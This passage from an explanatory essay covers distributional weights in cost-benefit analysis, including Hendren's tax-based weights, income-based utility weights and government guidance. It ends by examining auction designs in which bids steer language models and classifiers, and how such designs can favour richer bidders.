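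According to Shavell, whom Liscow cites, Posner later gave up wealth maximisation in favour of other goals that he calls pragmatic.

### Weights inside the compensation test

The compensation test seems to offer a simpler reason to leave dollars unweighted, provided that each dollar the gainers pay gives the losers a dollar. A policy passes the test if the gainers could compensate the losers. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren 2020) shows that the dollar-for-dollar condition does not hold if the payment has to go through the income tax. People change how much they earn when taxes change, so giving someone a dollar may cost the government more or less than a dollar.

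Let g(y) be the cost to the government of making people with income y better off by $1 through a tax cut, including any tax revenue it loses or gains because people change how much they earn. If s_i is person i's WTP for a policy, which is negative for losers, the policy passes Hendren's version of the test when

Σ g(y_i) × s_i > 0

Suppose that the government cuts taxes for people who earn about $15,000. Some people who earn slightly more will work less so that they qualify, and they will pay less tax. A tax cut for people on high incomes encourages many who earn slightly less to earn more, so the government recovers part of the cost. If we leave out people who start or stop working, and assume that extra income alone doesn't make people work less, the formula is

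g = 1 − ε × α × τ / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the marginal tax rate, and ε is the percentage by which earnings rise when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by one per cent. α depends on how quickly the number of people at each income falls as income rises. It is positive at high incomes, where the number falls quickly, and negative at low incomes. For example, if ε is 0.3, α is 1.5 and τ is 40 per cent, then g is 0.70, so a dollar of benefit costs the government 70 cents.

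Hendren calculated α and tax rates from all US income tax returns for 2012. He found that α changed from negative to positive at an income of about $43,000. He took the responses to taxes from earlier studies, using an ε of 0.3 for most taxpayers. For workers who receive the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages, he used 0.31 where the credit rises with earnings and 0.14 where it falls. He also added 9 per cent to the cost of helping these workers, because a larger credit draws more people into work, who then claim it.

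The resulting weights fall from about 1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution to about 0.65 at the top, although they rise slightly within the top 1 per cent. A dollar of benefit to the poorest therefore counts about 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the richest.

These weights are enough to change the verdict on the bypass. Suppose the residents are at the bottom of the income distribution and the drivers at the top. Giving the residents $30,000 through the income tax would cost the government $34,500, but taxing away the drivers' $50,000 gain would raise only $32,500. The bypass would therefore fall $2,000 short, despite its unweighted surplus of $20,000. A toll would avoid the problem. If each of the 1,000 drivers paid $30 and the residents received the money, the residents would be fully compensated and each driver would still be $20 ahead.

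The bypass differs from the earlier example of the road and the bus, where compensation through taxes did no extra harm to incentives. People got more from the road if they earned more, so the road gave them a reason to earn more, which the extra tax cancelled. The bypass's neighbours suffer the same noise whatever they earn, so compensating them through the income tax gives people a reason to earn less, and nothing about the bypass cancels it.

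A ratio of 1.77 is much smaller than the roughly 40 that an η of 1.6 implies for a tenfold gap in income. Hendren's weights measure how much it costs to move money between rich and poor, not how much good the money does. *Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019), a draft of the same paper, argues that the weights apply even if one disagrees with the current tax schedule.

Suppose a reformer thinks a dollar is worth 40 times as much to the poor as to the rich, and is considering a policy that costs the rich $5 for every $1 it gives the poor. By those weights, the policy is worthwhile. But changing the tax schedule would give the poor the same $1 and cost the rich only $1.77, so using the policy instead would be wasteful. Arnold Harberger made a similar objection to large distributional weights. The objection applies only if the government is willing to change taxes. If it isn't, the reformer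 has to choose between this policy and doing nothing, and the policy is better by the reformer's weights.

Hendren also used his weights to compare American incomes in 1979 and 2012. Average household income rose by about $18,300 after inflation, but much of the increase went to people at the top. He estimates that if the tax system had spread the growth evenly across the income distribution, the gain would have been about $15,000. This estimate depends a good deal on how strongly people respond to taxes, falling from $17,000 if ε is 0.1 to $13,000 if ε is 0.5. The weights are also specific to one country at one time. Hendren cites French estimates that put the weights close to zero for the highest incomes, which means that cutting top tax rates there would nearly pay for itself.

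Hendren's calculations are most reliable for small changes, and they assume that tax changes don't affect wages. They also work best when everyone with the same income gains or loses the same amount, which is not true of the bypass. Most people on $20,000 live nowhere near it, but an income tax cut large enough to compensate the residents would go to everyone on that income. To be sure that compensation could leave everyone better off, Hendren has to use the lowest WTP at each income, as though everyone on $20,000 lived beside the road.

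## Distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis

Most distributional weights, unlike Hendren's, measure how much good a dollar does each person. An analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses in money by that person's weight, which is higher for the poor, and then adds up the results.

### The formula and an example

The usual weight for person i is

w_i = (y_ref / y_i)^η

where y_i is the person's income and y_ref is a reference income, often the median. Because λ = y^(−η), the weight equals the marginal utility of money to person i divided by its marginal utility to someone on the reference income. For small changes, it cancels the factor of 1/λ that makes summed WTP favour the rich.

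Suppose a project imposes a $1,000 loss on someone with an income of $200,000 and brings a $300 gain to someone with an income of $20,000. If y_ref is $60,000 and η is 1.4, their weights are about 0.185 and 4.66. The weighted loss is about $185 and the weighted gain is nearly $1,400, so an unweighted net loss of $700 becomes a weighted net gain of about $1,211.

A weighted dollar represents the utility of one dollar to someone on the reference income, y_ref, which is $60,000 here. Changing y_ref multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can't change whether a project passes, but it does change the weighted total. The same project has a weighted gain of about $260 if y_ref is $20,000 and about $6,536 if it is $200,000. An analyst therefore shouldn't compare one project's weighted total with another's unweighted total.

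Acland and Greenberg calculated weights for American households in 2021, using their average estimate of η and the two ends of its confidence interval:

| | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | $23,250 | $44,250 | $78,400 | $128,000 | $554,500 |
| Weight if η = 1.18 | 4.20 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
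| Weight if η = 1.61 | 7.08 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Weight if η = 2.04 | 11.94 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The uncertainty about η matters much more when a policy's winners are far richer or poorer than its losers. Depending on η, a dollar at the 25th percentile counts between 3.5 and 9 times as much as a dollar at the 75th, while a dollar at the 10th percentile counts between about 42 and 650 times as much as one at the 99th.

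Many decisions don't need weights. When the poor gain from a policy whose unweighted total is positive, or lose from one whose total is negative, weights can only strengthen the result. Acland and Greenberg looked at 26 evaluations of American programmes that helped single parents on welfare find work, and 16 fell into one of these two groups. In one programme in Riverside, California, participants gained $2,951 each and everybody else gained $5,718 per participant.

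A later programme in Riverside was harder to judge. Participants lost $2,238 each, mostly because their benefits fell, while everybody else gained a total of $2,605 per participant. The unweighted total was slightly positive, but Acland and Greenberg's weights made it negative.

### Adding priority for the worse off

These weights correct only for differences in λ. Acland and Greenberg call them "utility weights" to distinguish them from "equity weights", which make an equal gain in utility count for more if it goes to someone badly off.

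In *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, Adler (2016) treats weighting as a practical way to apply a social welfare function. In his example, Jim, Sue and Laura have utilities of 10, 30 and 40 in outcome x and 11, 25 and 40 in outcome y. A utilitarian prefers x because its total utility is 80, compared with 76 for y.

Adler also discusses the Atkinson function, which gives priority to people with low utility. It ranks outcomes by the sum of

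u^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where u is a person's utility and γ sets the strength of the priority. If γ is 0, this is the utilitarian sum. If γ is 2, each person contributes −1/u, and the totals are about −0.158 for x and −0.156 for y. Outcome y is now slightly better, because Jim's gain of 1 outweighs Sue's loss of 5.

For a small change in income, the Atkinson function gives each person a weight proportional to λ × u^(−γ). Because u^(−γ) depends on the person's level of utility, the analyst has to decide where to set zero utility, and can't work this out from estimates of η. Suppose that utility is logarithmic in income and γ is 1. If utility is zero at an income of $1,000 a year, a gain in utility counts about 1.8 times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. If utility is zero at $10,000 a year, the gain counts about 4.3 times as much.

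Acland and Greenberg object that equity weights hide what a policy does. Suppose that, after correcting for λ, one policy makes the rich better off by 100 and the poor worse off by 25, while another makes the rich worse off by 100 and the poor better off by 75. The first raises total welfare by 75, and the second lowers it by 25. But with an equity weight of 2 on the poor, both score 50, so an official who saw only that score couldn't tell them apart.

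They would rather report each group's gains and losses separately, and the equity weight at which the verdict would change. This break-even weight is 4 for the policy that helps the rich and about 1.33 for the policy that helps the poor. A minister who thinks the welfare of the poor matters twice as much would accept both policies, without having to defend a weight of exactly 2.

Their method suits a minister considering one policy. It is less convenient for an agency choosing among dozens of projects, and they concede that break-even weights can't show which of two policies is better. They also admit to having "no defense" against someone who thinks that welfare and its distribution are both parts of a single social good. But such a person can still use the separate figures and apply their own γ.

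### Measuring in money or in days of health

In *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, Hammitt (2020) compares two health policies to show that the result of an unweighted analysis can depend on the unit the analyst adds up. Leaving dollars unweighted therefore may not be neutral.

Suppose a poor person would pay $50 for an extra day of healthy life and a rich person would pay $500. Policy A gives the poor person 20 days, and policy B gives the rich person 4 days. Either policy costs each of them $750.

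| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit in money | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost in money | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Net benefit in money | −$500 | +$500 |
| Benefit in days | 20 | 4 |
| Cost in days | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Net benefit in days | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The $750 is worth 15 days to the poor person and 1.5 days to the rich person, so the cost comes to 16.5 days. Policy B passes the cost-benefit test when measured in money but fails when measured in days, while policy A does the reverse. Although neither calculation uses explicit weights, converting dollars into days gives the poor person's dollars ten times the weight of the rich person's, because it divides the poor person's dollars by 50 and the rich person's by 500.

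The conflict would disappear if the two people could trade health for money at a common price, as they can with bread. Because they can't, the analyst has to choose between adding up dollars, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and adding up days, which assumes that a day is. Many people will find the assumption about days easier to believe, but Hammitt considers either choice a value judgment. His example counts against the common claim that unweighted analysis measures efficiency and leaves questions of fairness to others.

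### Harberger's objection

At an η of 1.4, a dollar is worth about 25 times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $200,000. The project that costs the rich person $1,000 would therefore pass even if the poor person gained only $40. The economist Arnold Harberger argued in 1978 and 1980 against weights that would allow such wasteful projects to pass.

Acland and Greenberg reply that Harberger measured the waste in dollars. If the weights are right, the poor person gains as much utility from $40 as the rich person loses with $1,000, so the project wastes money without reducing total welfare. The comparison also looks less strange when the amounts are expressed as shares of income, since $1,000 is 0.5 per cent of the rich person's income and $40 is 0.2 per cent of the poor person's. Someone who thinks equal percentages matter equally would set η at 1 and require the poor person to gain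 at least $100.

But Harberger's argument about cheaper transfers applies even if we accept the weights. Hammitt summarises it as the rule that no benefit should count for more than the lowest cost of achieving it. Hendren's weights imply that delivering $1 to the poor person through taxes costs $1.77, so the government could deliver the $300 for $531. Spending $1,000 on the project would therefore be a mistake unless it brought the poor person at least $565. This limit on the weights applies only if the government would actually make the transfer.

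*Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) describes two polluting firms whose clean-up costs fall on different groups, one of which has twice the weight of the other. Under the best weighted plan, the firm whose costs fall on the lower-weighted group cuts pollution until the last unit it cuts costs twice as much as the other firm's. This spares the higher-weighted group some of the cost, but makes the total cost higher than necessary. Both groups could be better off if the lower-weighted group could pay the other firm to do more of the clean-up.

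### One value for every life

Some analyses contain implicit distributional weights. American agencies usually apply the same value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone, although richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of death. Hahn and Muller assume that the VSL rises by 0.7 per cent when income rises by one per cent. If the VSL is $10 million for someone on $60,000, it is then about $4.6 million for someone on $20,000 and about $23.2 million for someone on $200,000. Using $10 million for all three multiplies the poorest person's own valuation by about 2.2 and the richest person's by about 0.43.

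This hidden weight applies to risks of death but not to the costs of reducing them, so it doesn't always help the poor. Suppose a safety rule cuts everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000 and costs $70 a person. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $100 each, so the rule passes. But the person on $20,000 would pay only about $46 for it. If the rule raises their bills by $70, they are $24 worse off by their own valuation. If richer people bear most of the cost and this person pays only $10, they are $36 better off.

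Hahn and Muller reach the same conclusion with a model in which a planner chooses how much pollution control to provide for a low-income and a high-income person. In their numerical example, the low-income person pays 15 per cent of the cost and would like 6.7 units. The planner provides 4.1 units using each person's own VSL and 5.2 units using the average, so the low-income person prefers the average. If the low-income person paid more than about 27 per cent of the cost and the other numbers stayed the same, they would prefer separate values.

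American agencies still value air travellers' time more highly than bus riders'. According to the LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an hour saved by building an airport counts for $63 and an hour saved on a bus line for $25, so the bus line has to save about two and a half times as many hours to be credited with the same benefit.

An analyst who adds explicit weights needs to remove any hidden ones first, because the formula applies to the person's own WTP. In the example above, the poor person's own VSL of $4.6 million becomes about $21.6 million after weighting. Multiplying the uniform $10 million by the same weight would give $46.6 million, which corrects for income twice. Even $21.6 million may look too high, since it implies that the poor person loses more utility by dying than someone on $60,000 does. This implication comes from the conflict, described earlier,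 between VSL evidence and estimates of η.

### The dictator paradox

The formula gives enormous weights to people with almost no income. With y_ref at $60,000 and η at 1.4, a household on $100 a year has a weight of about 7,750, and a household on $1 has a weight of nearly 5 million. Hahn and Muller call this the "dictator paradox", because a few very poor households can decide the result for everyone.

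They tested it on a proposal to lower the American limit on fine airborne particles, which can cause fatal illness, from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. They combined pollution readings from 51 counties with the incomes of about 242,600 households, used a VSL that varied with income, and set η at 1.4. They assumed everyone in a county would pay the same amount for each microgram of improvement. The table gives the net benefits in millions of dollars.

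| How they grouped incomes | No weights | Weights on benefits and costs | Weights on benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each household separately | 394 | −11,600 | 676 |
| Four income groups | 406 | 436 | 513 |
| Two income groups | 425 | 400 | 430 |

Five households with almost no income accounted for about $7 billion of the $11.6 billion loss. Grouping the households removed the loss, because the average income of a group is never close to zero. Averaging also lowers the weights at ordinary incomes, but by less. In the earlier example, two people with incomes of $10,000 and $30,000 have an average weight of about 7.5, but an analyst who gave both the weight for their average income of $20,000 would use 4.66.

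The huge loss also depends on the assumption that everyone pays the same. In the model, VSL varies with income, so a household with almost no income would pay almost nothing to avoid a risk of death. Yet that household pays as much for cleaner air as any other, and its cost is multiplied by an enormous weight. When Hahn and Muller instead made costs proportional to income, the policy had a weighted net benefit of $688 million. When they also required every household to pay at least $20 a year, it had a net loss of about $150 million.

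These results are good evidence that an analyst can get almost any answer by changing how the poorest households are counted, but much weaker evidence about cleaner air. The standard deviation of the $11.6 billion loss was $51.4 billion. A household that reports an income of nearly zero may also be living on savings, a student loan or help from relatives, in which case an extra dollar is worth far less to it than the formula implies. Hahn and Muller acknowledge that measuring consumption instead of income might make the results less dramatic. The formula also assumes that η stays the same at incomes where, Acland warns, economists know little about λ.

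One remedy is to cap the weights. In 2024 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told its analysts to treat every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at the 5th percentile. Hahn and Muller call such limits arbitrary and worry about how they treat the poorest. An analysis published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) found that limits at the top and bottom sometimes noticeably change the result. A cap undervalues gains to people who really are destitute, but that seems a smaller error than letting five survey responses determine a national air-quality standard. Analysts could reduce the error by using consumption data where they have them, and they could report results with and without the cap.

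Hahn and Muller argue that anyone who uses distributional weights should apply them to costs as well as benefits, though they don't endorse using the weights. A policy that cleans the air in poor districts can still leave residents worse off if it raises their electricity bills by more than the cleaner air is worth to them.

### What governments recommend

The World Bank used distributional weights for a time, according to Adler, but few governments have adopted them. In the United States, Circular A-4 guides federal agencies in analysing proposed regulations. The 2003 version called for a separate description of distributional effects and didn't mention weights. Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, date the final text of a new version to November 2023. The new version suggested for the first time that agencies could weight costs and benefits by income.

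In 2025 the Trump administration directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues the circular, to revoke the new version and return to the 2003 one. The 2003 version gives agencies no weights to use, but Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) point out in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* that it still encourages them to quantify important distributional effects.

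The British Treasury goes further. It has encouraged weights since 2003 in the Green Book, its manual for judging policies and projects, and it asks analysts to justify leaving them out. According to a technical review for the Department for Transport, the 2022 edition recommends an η of 1.3, based on the work of Layard and colleagues. At that value, the weighted gain from the project in the first example would be about $1,042 instead of $1,211.

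The advice is hard to follow in transport appraisal. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies in Leeds. In the final report, *Distribution Incidence Research*, Batley (2026) finds the arguments for weights persuasive but describes serious practical barriers. Only a few British transport models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for the rest.

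Finding out who finally benefits from better transport is also difficult. Suppose a faster train is worth $300 a year to a tenant with an income of $20,000, and the landlord, with an income of $200,000, responds by raising the annual rent by $250. The unweighted total is still $300, so a conventional analysis can ignore the rent increase. With the weights from the first example, the weighted benefit falls from nearly $1,400 to about $279. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit of transport projects passes into rents, wages and prices, but could not produce figures reliable enough for official use.

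In the long run, Batley would like models to follow the benefits through all these markets and weight them by the income of whoever ends up with them. Until then, he recommends weighting travellers by income and leaving out the effects on other markets. The department has been developing weights based on the type of transport and the purpose and length of the journey, because its models already record these. A lawyer and a cleaner who drive the same distance to work would get the same weight, even though the weights are meant to account for differences in income.

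Batley suggests that the department test its method on past funding bids to see whether it would have led to the same choices. He suspects that it might rule out some bus lanes in large provincial cities. He also warns that weighted benefit-cost ratios are not comparable with unweighted ones, so the department may have to redefine its categories of value for money.

### How often analysts use them

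Cecot and colleagues examined 907 analyses of proposed policies from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union between 2016 and 2020. Only 9 per cent of the American analyses, 6 per cent of the British and 7 per cent of the European discussed effects on any demographic group, even qualitatively. Two American analyses, one European and no British calculated a group's net benefits.

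Only five of the analyses in the study used distributional weights. All five were among the 489 British analyses, and they mainly concerned policies that transferred income between rich and poor. Britain therefore has very little experience of using weights in regulation, although the White House defended its 2023 guidance partly by saying that Britain had used weighted analysis "for two decades". But the study generally left out public spending and taxation, where British officials may have used weights more often.

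Political interest alone doesn't seem to make agencies work out whether each group gains or loses overall. Cecot and colleagues also looked at eight distributional analyses from the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made equity a priority. Agencies discussed environmental justice more often than before, but none of the eight analyses calculated net benefits for a particular group.

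An earlier study suggests one reason why weights are so rare. Cecot and Hahn (2022), in *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, found that about a fifth of 187 American analyses broke down some benefits by group, and about a fifth did so for some costs. But the benefits were typically broken down by demographic group and the costs by industry. To weight an industry's costs by income, an analyst would first have to work out how much of them reaches households through prices, wages and profits, and which households pay.

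## AI systems that weight people by what they pay

A cost-benefit analysis is only advice, so an official who sees that a bypass would harm its poor neighbours can still refuse to build it. But if developers include people's bids in an AI system's objective, the system applies the weights implicit in those bids every time it runs, and nobody has to approve the result.

Payments create a payment-weighted objective when they change the behaviour of a system that other people also use. If a hotel pays to have an assistant recommend it, everyone who asks where to stay may get a different answer, including people who paid nothing. Many payments for AI affect access instead, as the price of medicine does. If a company charges for its best model, people who can't afford it have to use a weaker one, but the payments needn't change how either model behaves.

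Computer scientists have designed several auctions for this kind of influence, because people have no reason to be honest about how much they care if exaggerating is free. A well-designed auction charges for influence in a way that makes honesty the best strategy. But an honest bid is still the bidder's WTP, which is roughly their gain in utility divided by their λ.

### Bidding for the next word

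A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed an auction that works on these probabilities. Each advertiser supplies a bid and a language model that writes the kind of text it wants. The simplest version of the auction mixes the models in proportion to the bids:

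q(t) = Σ b_i × p_i(t) / Σ b_i

Here t is a possible next token, p_i(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives it, b_i is advertiser i's bid, and q(t) is the probability that the auction gives it. If an airline bids $3 and a hotel bids $1, and their models give the word "fly" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the auction gives it a probability of 0.5. The auctioneer could get the same result by choosing one model at random to write each token, with chances proportional to the bids, so the airline's model would write about three quarters of the text.

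An advertiser pays only when its bid changes the token, and it pays the lowest bid that would have made the same change.

Another version averages the logarithms of the probabilities, but it can move the text away from what a bidder wants. Suppose two advertisers' models both assign a token a probability of 0.5 but assign different probabilities to the other tokens. With equal bids, this version can raise that token's probability to about 0.56, which neither advertiser wants.

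Dütting and colleagues tried both versions on a modified copy of Google's Bard, using invented brands. When "Alpha Airlines" and "Beta Resort" bid for a one-sentence advertisement about Hawaii, the simple mixture mentioned both brands when Alpha's share of the bids was between 40 and 75 per cent. Averaging the logarithms did so only at 45 and 50 per cent. When two rival hotels bid, neither version advertised both hotels, and the simple mixture sometimes combined their names into a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel". These are single samples of text, so they are evidence that bids can steer a model, but not of how reliably.

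Dütting and colleagues don't claim that this auction maximises social welfare. They argue that a language model reveals which text an advertiser prefers, but not how much the advertiser values it. Their auction minimises the total mismatch between the advertisers' probabilities and its own, weighting each advertiser's mismatch by that advertiser's bid. They contrast this with methods for combining citizens' proposals for a public budget, which involve no payments and give every participant equal weight.

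### Bidding for a whole reply

Selling text one token at a time can leave an advertiser with something useless. An airline might pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights, then lose the bidding for the next word, which would have been its name. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, raise this problem and propose an auction called MOSAIC, which works on whole replies. It starts from a reference model, which answers users without regard to advertisers, and makes replies more likely when advertisers value them more:

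π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(Σ r_i(x, y) / τ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the user's question and y is a possible reply.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model would give that reply.
- r_i(x, y) is advertiser i's "reward", the value it places on the reply.
- τ sets how closely the system stays to the reference model. The larger τ is, the less the rewards matter.
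- π(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the reply. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", because the probabilities have to be scaled so that they add up to one.

If advertisers state their rewards in dollars, τ acts as a price for changing the answer. Suppose τ is $2,000 and the reference model is ten times less likely to give one reply than another. Together, advertisers would have to value the less likely reply at about $4,605 more than the other to make the two equally likely.

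Soumalias and colleagues define the social welfare of a reply as τ × log π_ref(y|x) + Σ r_i(x, y). The first term stands in for the reply's value to the user, who makes no bid, and it rises with the probability that the reference model would give that reply. The second term is the reply's total value to the advertisers.

In practice the system generates a set of candidate replies, calculates the advertisers' rewards for each, and draws one at random with probabilities that approximate the formula's. The payment rule makes honest reporting the best strategy whatever the other advertisers do. The proof assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that an advertiser's utility is its reward minus its payment. The assumption is reasonable for a company paying a few cents to appear in a reply. It also means that a dollar of reward adds the same amount to the total whichever advertiser receives it.

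The experiments used Llama 2, an openly available language model, and 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers. The researchers ran each question 25 times. Candidate answers from the ordinary reference model gave advertisers almost no benefit, because that model hardly ever mentions particular brands. When the researchers told the model to try to mention the advertisers, four candidates brought the result closer to the ideal formula than 20 ordinary ones had, and 20 candidates almost matched their estimate of the ideal. An adjustment to the payments raised the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility from 0.4 to 0.8, so advertisers who added more value kept more of it.

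None of this tested the effect of money. The researchers calculated each advertiser's reward from how much more likely its own model was than the reference model to give a reply. They used the same scale for both advertisers, so neither had more to spend than the other.

Soumalias and colleagues also point out that staying out of this auction can leave an advertiser worse off. Someone who doesn't bid for a painting is no worse off than before, but an advertiser who doesn't bid in MOSAIC is still affected by the reply, which may now promote its rivals. The same would be true of anyone who depended on a shared AI system and couldn't afford to bid.

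### When a rich person and a poor person bid

Soumalias and colleagues say MOSAIC can be used in "any setting with monetary transfers", not only in advertising. Neither they nor Dütting and colleagues discuss bidders' wealth in their main texts. The following illustration, which is not a result from the paper, applies MOSAIC's formula to two private individuals.

Suppose that two patients rely on the same medical AI system, and that its developer can tune it to manage either patient's illness well, but not both. The reference version is equally likely to use either setting. The rich patient would gain 0.05 in utility from one setting and the poor patient would gain 0.25 from the other. They bid $9,754 and $4,424, the sums that people with these gains offered for the clinic place under logarithmic utility. If τ is $2,000, the probability that the system uses the rich patient's setting is

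e^(9,754/2,000) / (e^(9,754/2,000) + e^(4,424/2,000)) ≈ 0.93

The poor patient would gain five times as much but gets their way only about one time in fifteen. If the choice of setting were treated as a single token in the simple token auction, the rich patient's chance would be about 0.69, which is their share of the money. Their chance is higher under MOSAIC here because MOSAIC raises e to the power of each bid, so the odds depend on the difference between the bids divided by τ.

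The developer can weaken this effect by raising τ:

| τ | Chance of the rich patient's setting | Average total gain in utility, before payments |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | over 0.99 | 0.05 |
| $2,000 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| $10,000 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| $50,000 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Bids ignored | 0.50 | 0.15 |

At every value of τ, the auction does worse than a coin toss, which ignores the bids. Always using the poor patient's setting would give a total gain of 0.25. A better reference model helps, but perhaps less than expected. If the reference version were nine times as likely to use the poor patient's setting as the rich patient's, the bids would still give the rich patient's setting a chance of about 0.61 of being used when τ is $2,000.

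MOSAIC's payment rule would charge the rich patient about $3,860 and the poor patient about $170, whichever setting the system used. The money goes to whoever runs the auction, so the rich patient doesn't compensate the poor one. If the poor patient couldn't bid at all, the rich patient's chance would rise above 0.99. With stakes this large, the guarantee of honest bidding is also only approximate, because a dollar becomes more valuable to the poor patient as they pay.

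A shared system gives poor people one advantage over bidding for a single clinic place, because people who want the same setting can add their bids together. Two poor patients with the same illness would offer $8,848 between them and reduce the rich patient's chance to about 0.61, although together they would gain ten times as much as the rich patient. With three, the rich patient's chance would fall to about 0.15. Enough poor patients can therefore outbid a rich one, but each still counts for less than half as much in the total.

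### Bidding for correct predictions

*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes an auction in which users bid, rather than companies as in advertising auctions. The paper is about classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients who have a disease and patients who don't. Usually no classifier is right about everybody, so training one partly determines who gets a correct prediction. Ordinary training is designed to make as many predictions correct as possible, which treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone.

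Sadi and colleagues think this wastes an opportunity, because a correct diagnosis may matter far more to one user than to another. They define social welfare as the average of

v_i if the prediction for user i is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where v_i is what user i would pay for a correct prediction. The system can't observe v_i, and if it simply asked, everyone would name the highest value allowed. Users therefore bid, and the developer trains the classifier to minimise

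(1/m) × Σ b_i × ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + a penalty for complexity

Here m is the number of users in the training data, b_i is user i's bid, x_i is the system's data about that user and y_i is the user's correct group. The classifier gives the user a score, f(x_i), and predicts one group if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The loss, ℓ, is larger when the score favours the wrong group. The penalty makes the classifier less likely to fit quirks of the training data. Doubling a user's bid has the same effect on training as including that user twice.

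A user who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would have secured it, which is often zero. Users who get a wrong prediction pay nothing, and neither does anyone who uses the classifier after training. Sadi and colleagues prove that for a common family of linear classifiers, expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however many users there are. As more users take part, each has less power to change the classifier, so only those close to the line between the two groups may have to pay. For classifiers that copy the answers of the most similar users, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of users.

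They tested the method on public data about American incomes, with simulated values instead of real bids. When the values depended on how many hours people worked, training for welfare increased welfare by up to 5 per cent and reduced accuracy only slightly. When they gave one of the two groups higher values than the other, welfare rose by up to 23 per cent and accuracy fell by up to 21 per cent. The high-value group got more correct predictions and the low-value group got fewer. In their tests of payments on these data, no more than 20 people paid.

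That shift is an improvement if the high-value group has more at stake. If its members bid more only because they are richer, the same shift harms the people who need correct predictions most. Suppose a classifier can be right about either 30 rich users or 100 poor ones. Each rich user earns $200,000 and bids $400, and each poor user earns $20,000 and bids $100. The rich users' bids add up to $12,000 and the poor users' to $10,000, so the classifier is right about the rich users and wrong about the poor ones. At an η of 1, the poor users would together have gained over eight times as much utility.

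In this example the rich users would pay nothing, because if any one of them had bid zero, the other 29 would still have outbid the poor users by $11,600 to $10,000. Sadi and colleagues treat low payments as an advantage, since the aim is to improve predictions and not to raise money. But low payments also mean that rich users can get their way because of what they would have paid, without giving up the money. The effect can also last, because later users, who don't bid, get a classifier whose errors still fall on people who resemble the poor users in the training data.

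Sadi and colleagues come closer to discussing this problem than the other researchers behind these auctions. They warn that some users may "lack the financial means to submit bids matching their true values", which could be unfair. The warning is right but too narrow, because the 100 poor users in the example can easily afford their honest $100 bids. They lose because the total doesn't reflect that $100 is worth more to them than to the rich users.

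The case for the auction is much stronger when users have similar incomes. Suppose two neighbours earn the same salary. One would pay $200 for a correct diagnosis because she is about to decide on surgery, while the other would pay $5 out of curiosity. Ordinary training gives them equal weight and so misses a real difference that their bids reveal. Sadi and colleagues also show that training only for accuracy can lead to arbitrarily low welfare.

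### Advertising and the quality of the answer

People who ask an assistant a question usually want a good answer and not an advertisement. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose an auction that can refuse advertisements altogether. Before writing each part of a reply, the system compares the available advertisements with ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page. It considers only the advertisements whose bids reach a minimum price:

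minimum bid = value of the ordinary content / relevance of the advertisement

Social welfare in this design is the advertisers' expected value from clicks plus the value of the ordinary content. The minimum price keeps out any advertisement that would lower the total. The system then chooses at random among the remaining advertisements and the ordinary content, giving better odds to those with higher value and relevance.

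One test used the question "What can I visit on a trip to Hawaii?" and five invented advertisers. The ordinary content had a relevance of 0.80, which gives it a value of about 1.67 under the formula Han and Dai chose for this test. The table shows the resulting minimum bids for the first sentence of the reply.

| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Minimum bid | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
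| SunWing | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

Han and Dai compared their auction with an earlier design that put an advertisement in every sentence. Over 100 trials, the version of their auction that allowed repeated advertisements put an average of 2.15 in each three-sentence reply, instead of the earlier design's three. Revenue per advertisement rose from 1.13 to 1.64 and social welfare from 5.00 to 5.90. Its replies were also more similar to replies without advertisements. One answer from the earlier design recommended NovaSkin's skin care in its advice about Hawaii, while one from the new design ended with a sentence that suggested a palace and a museum and contained no advertisement.

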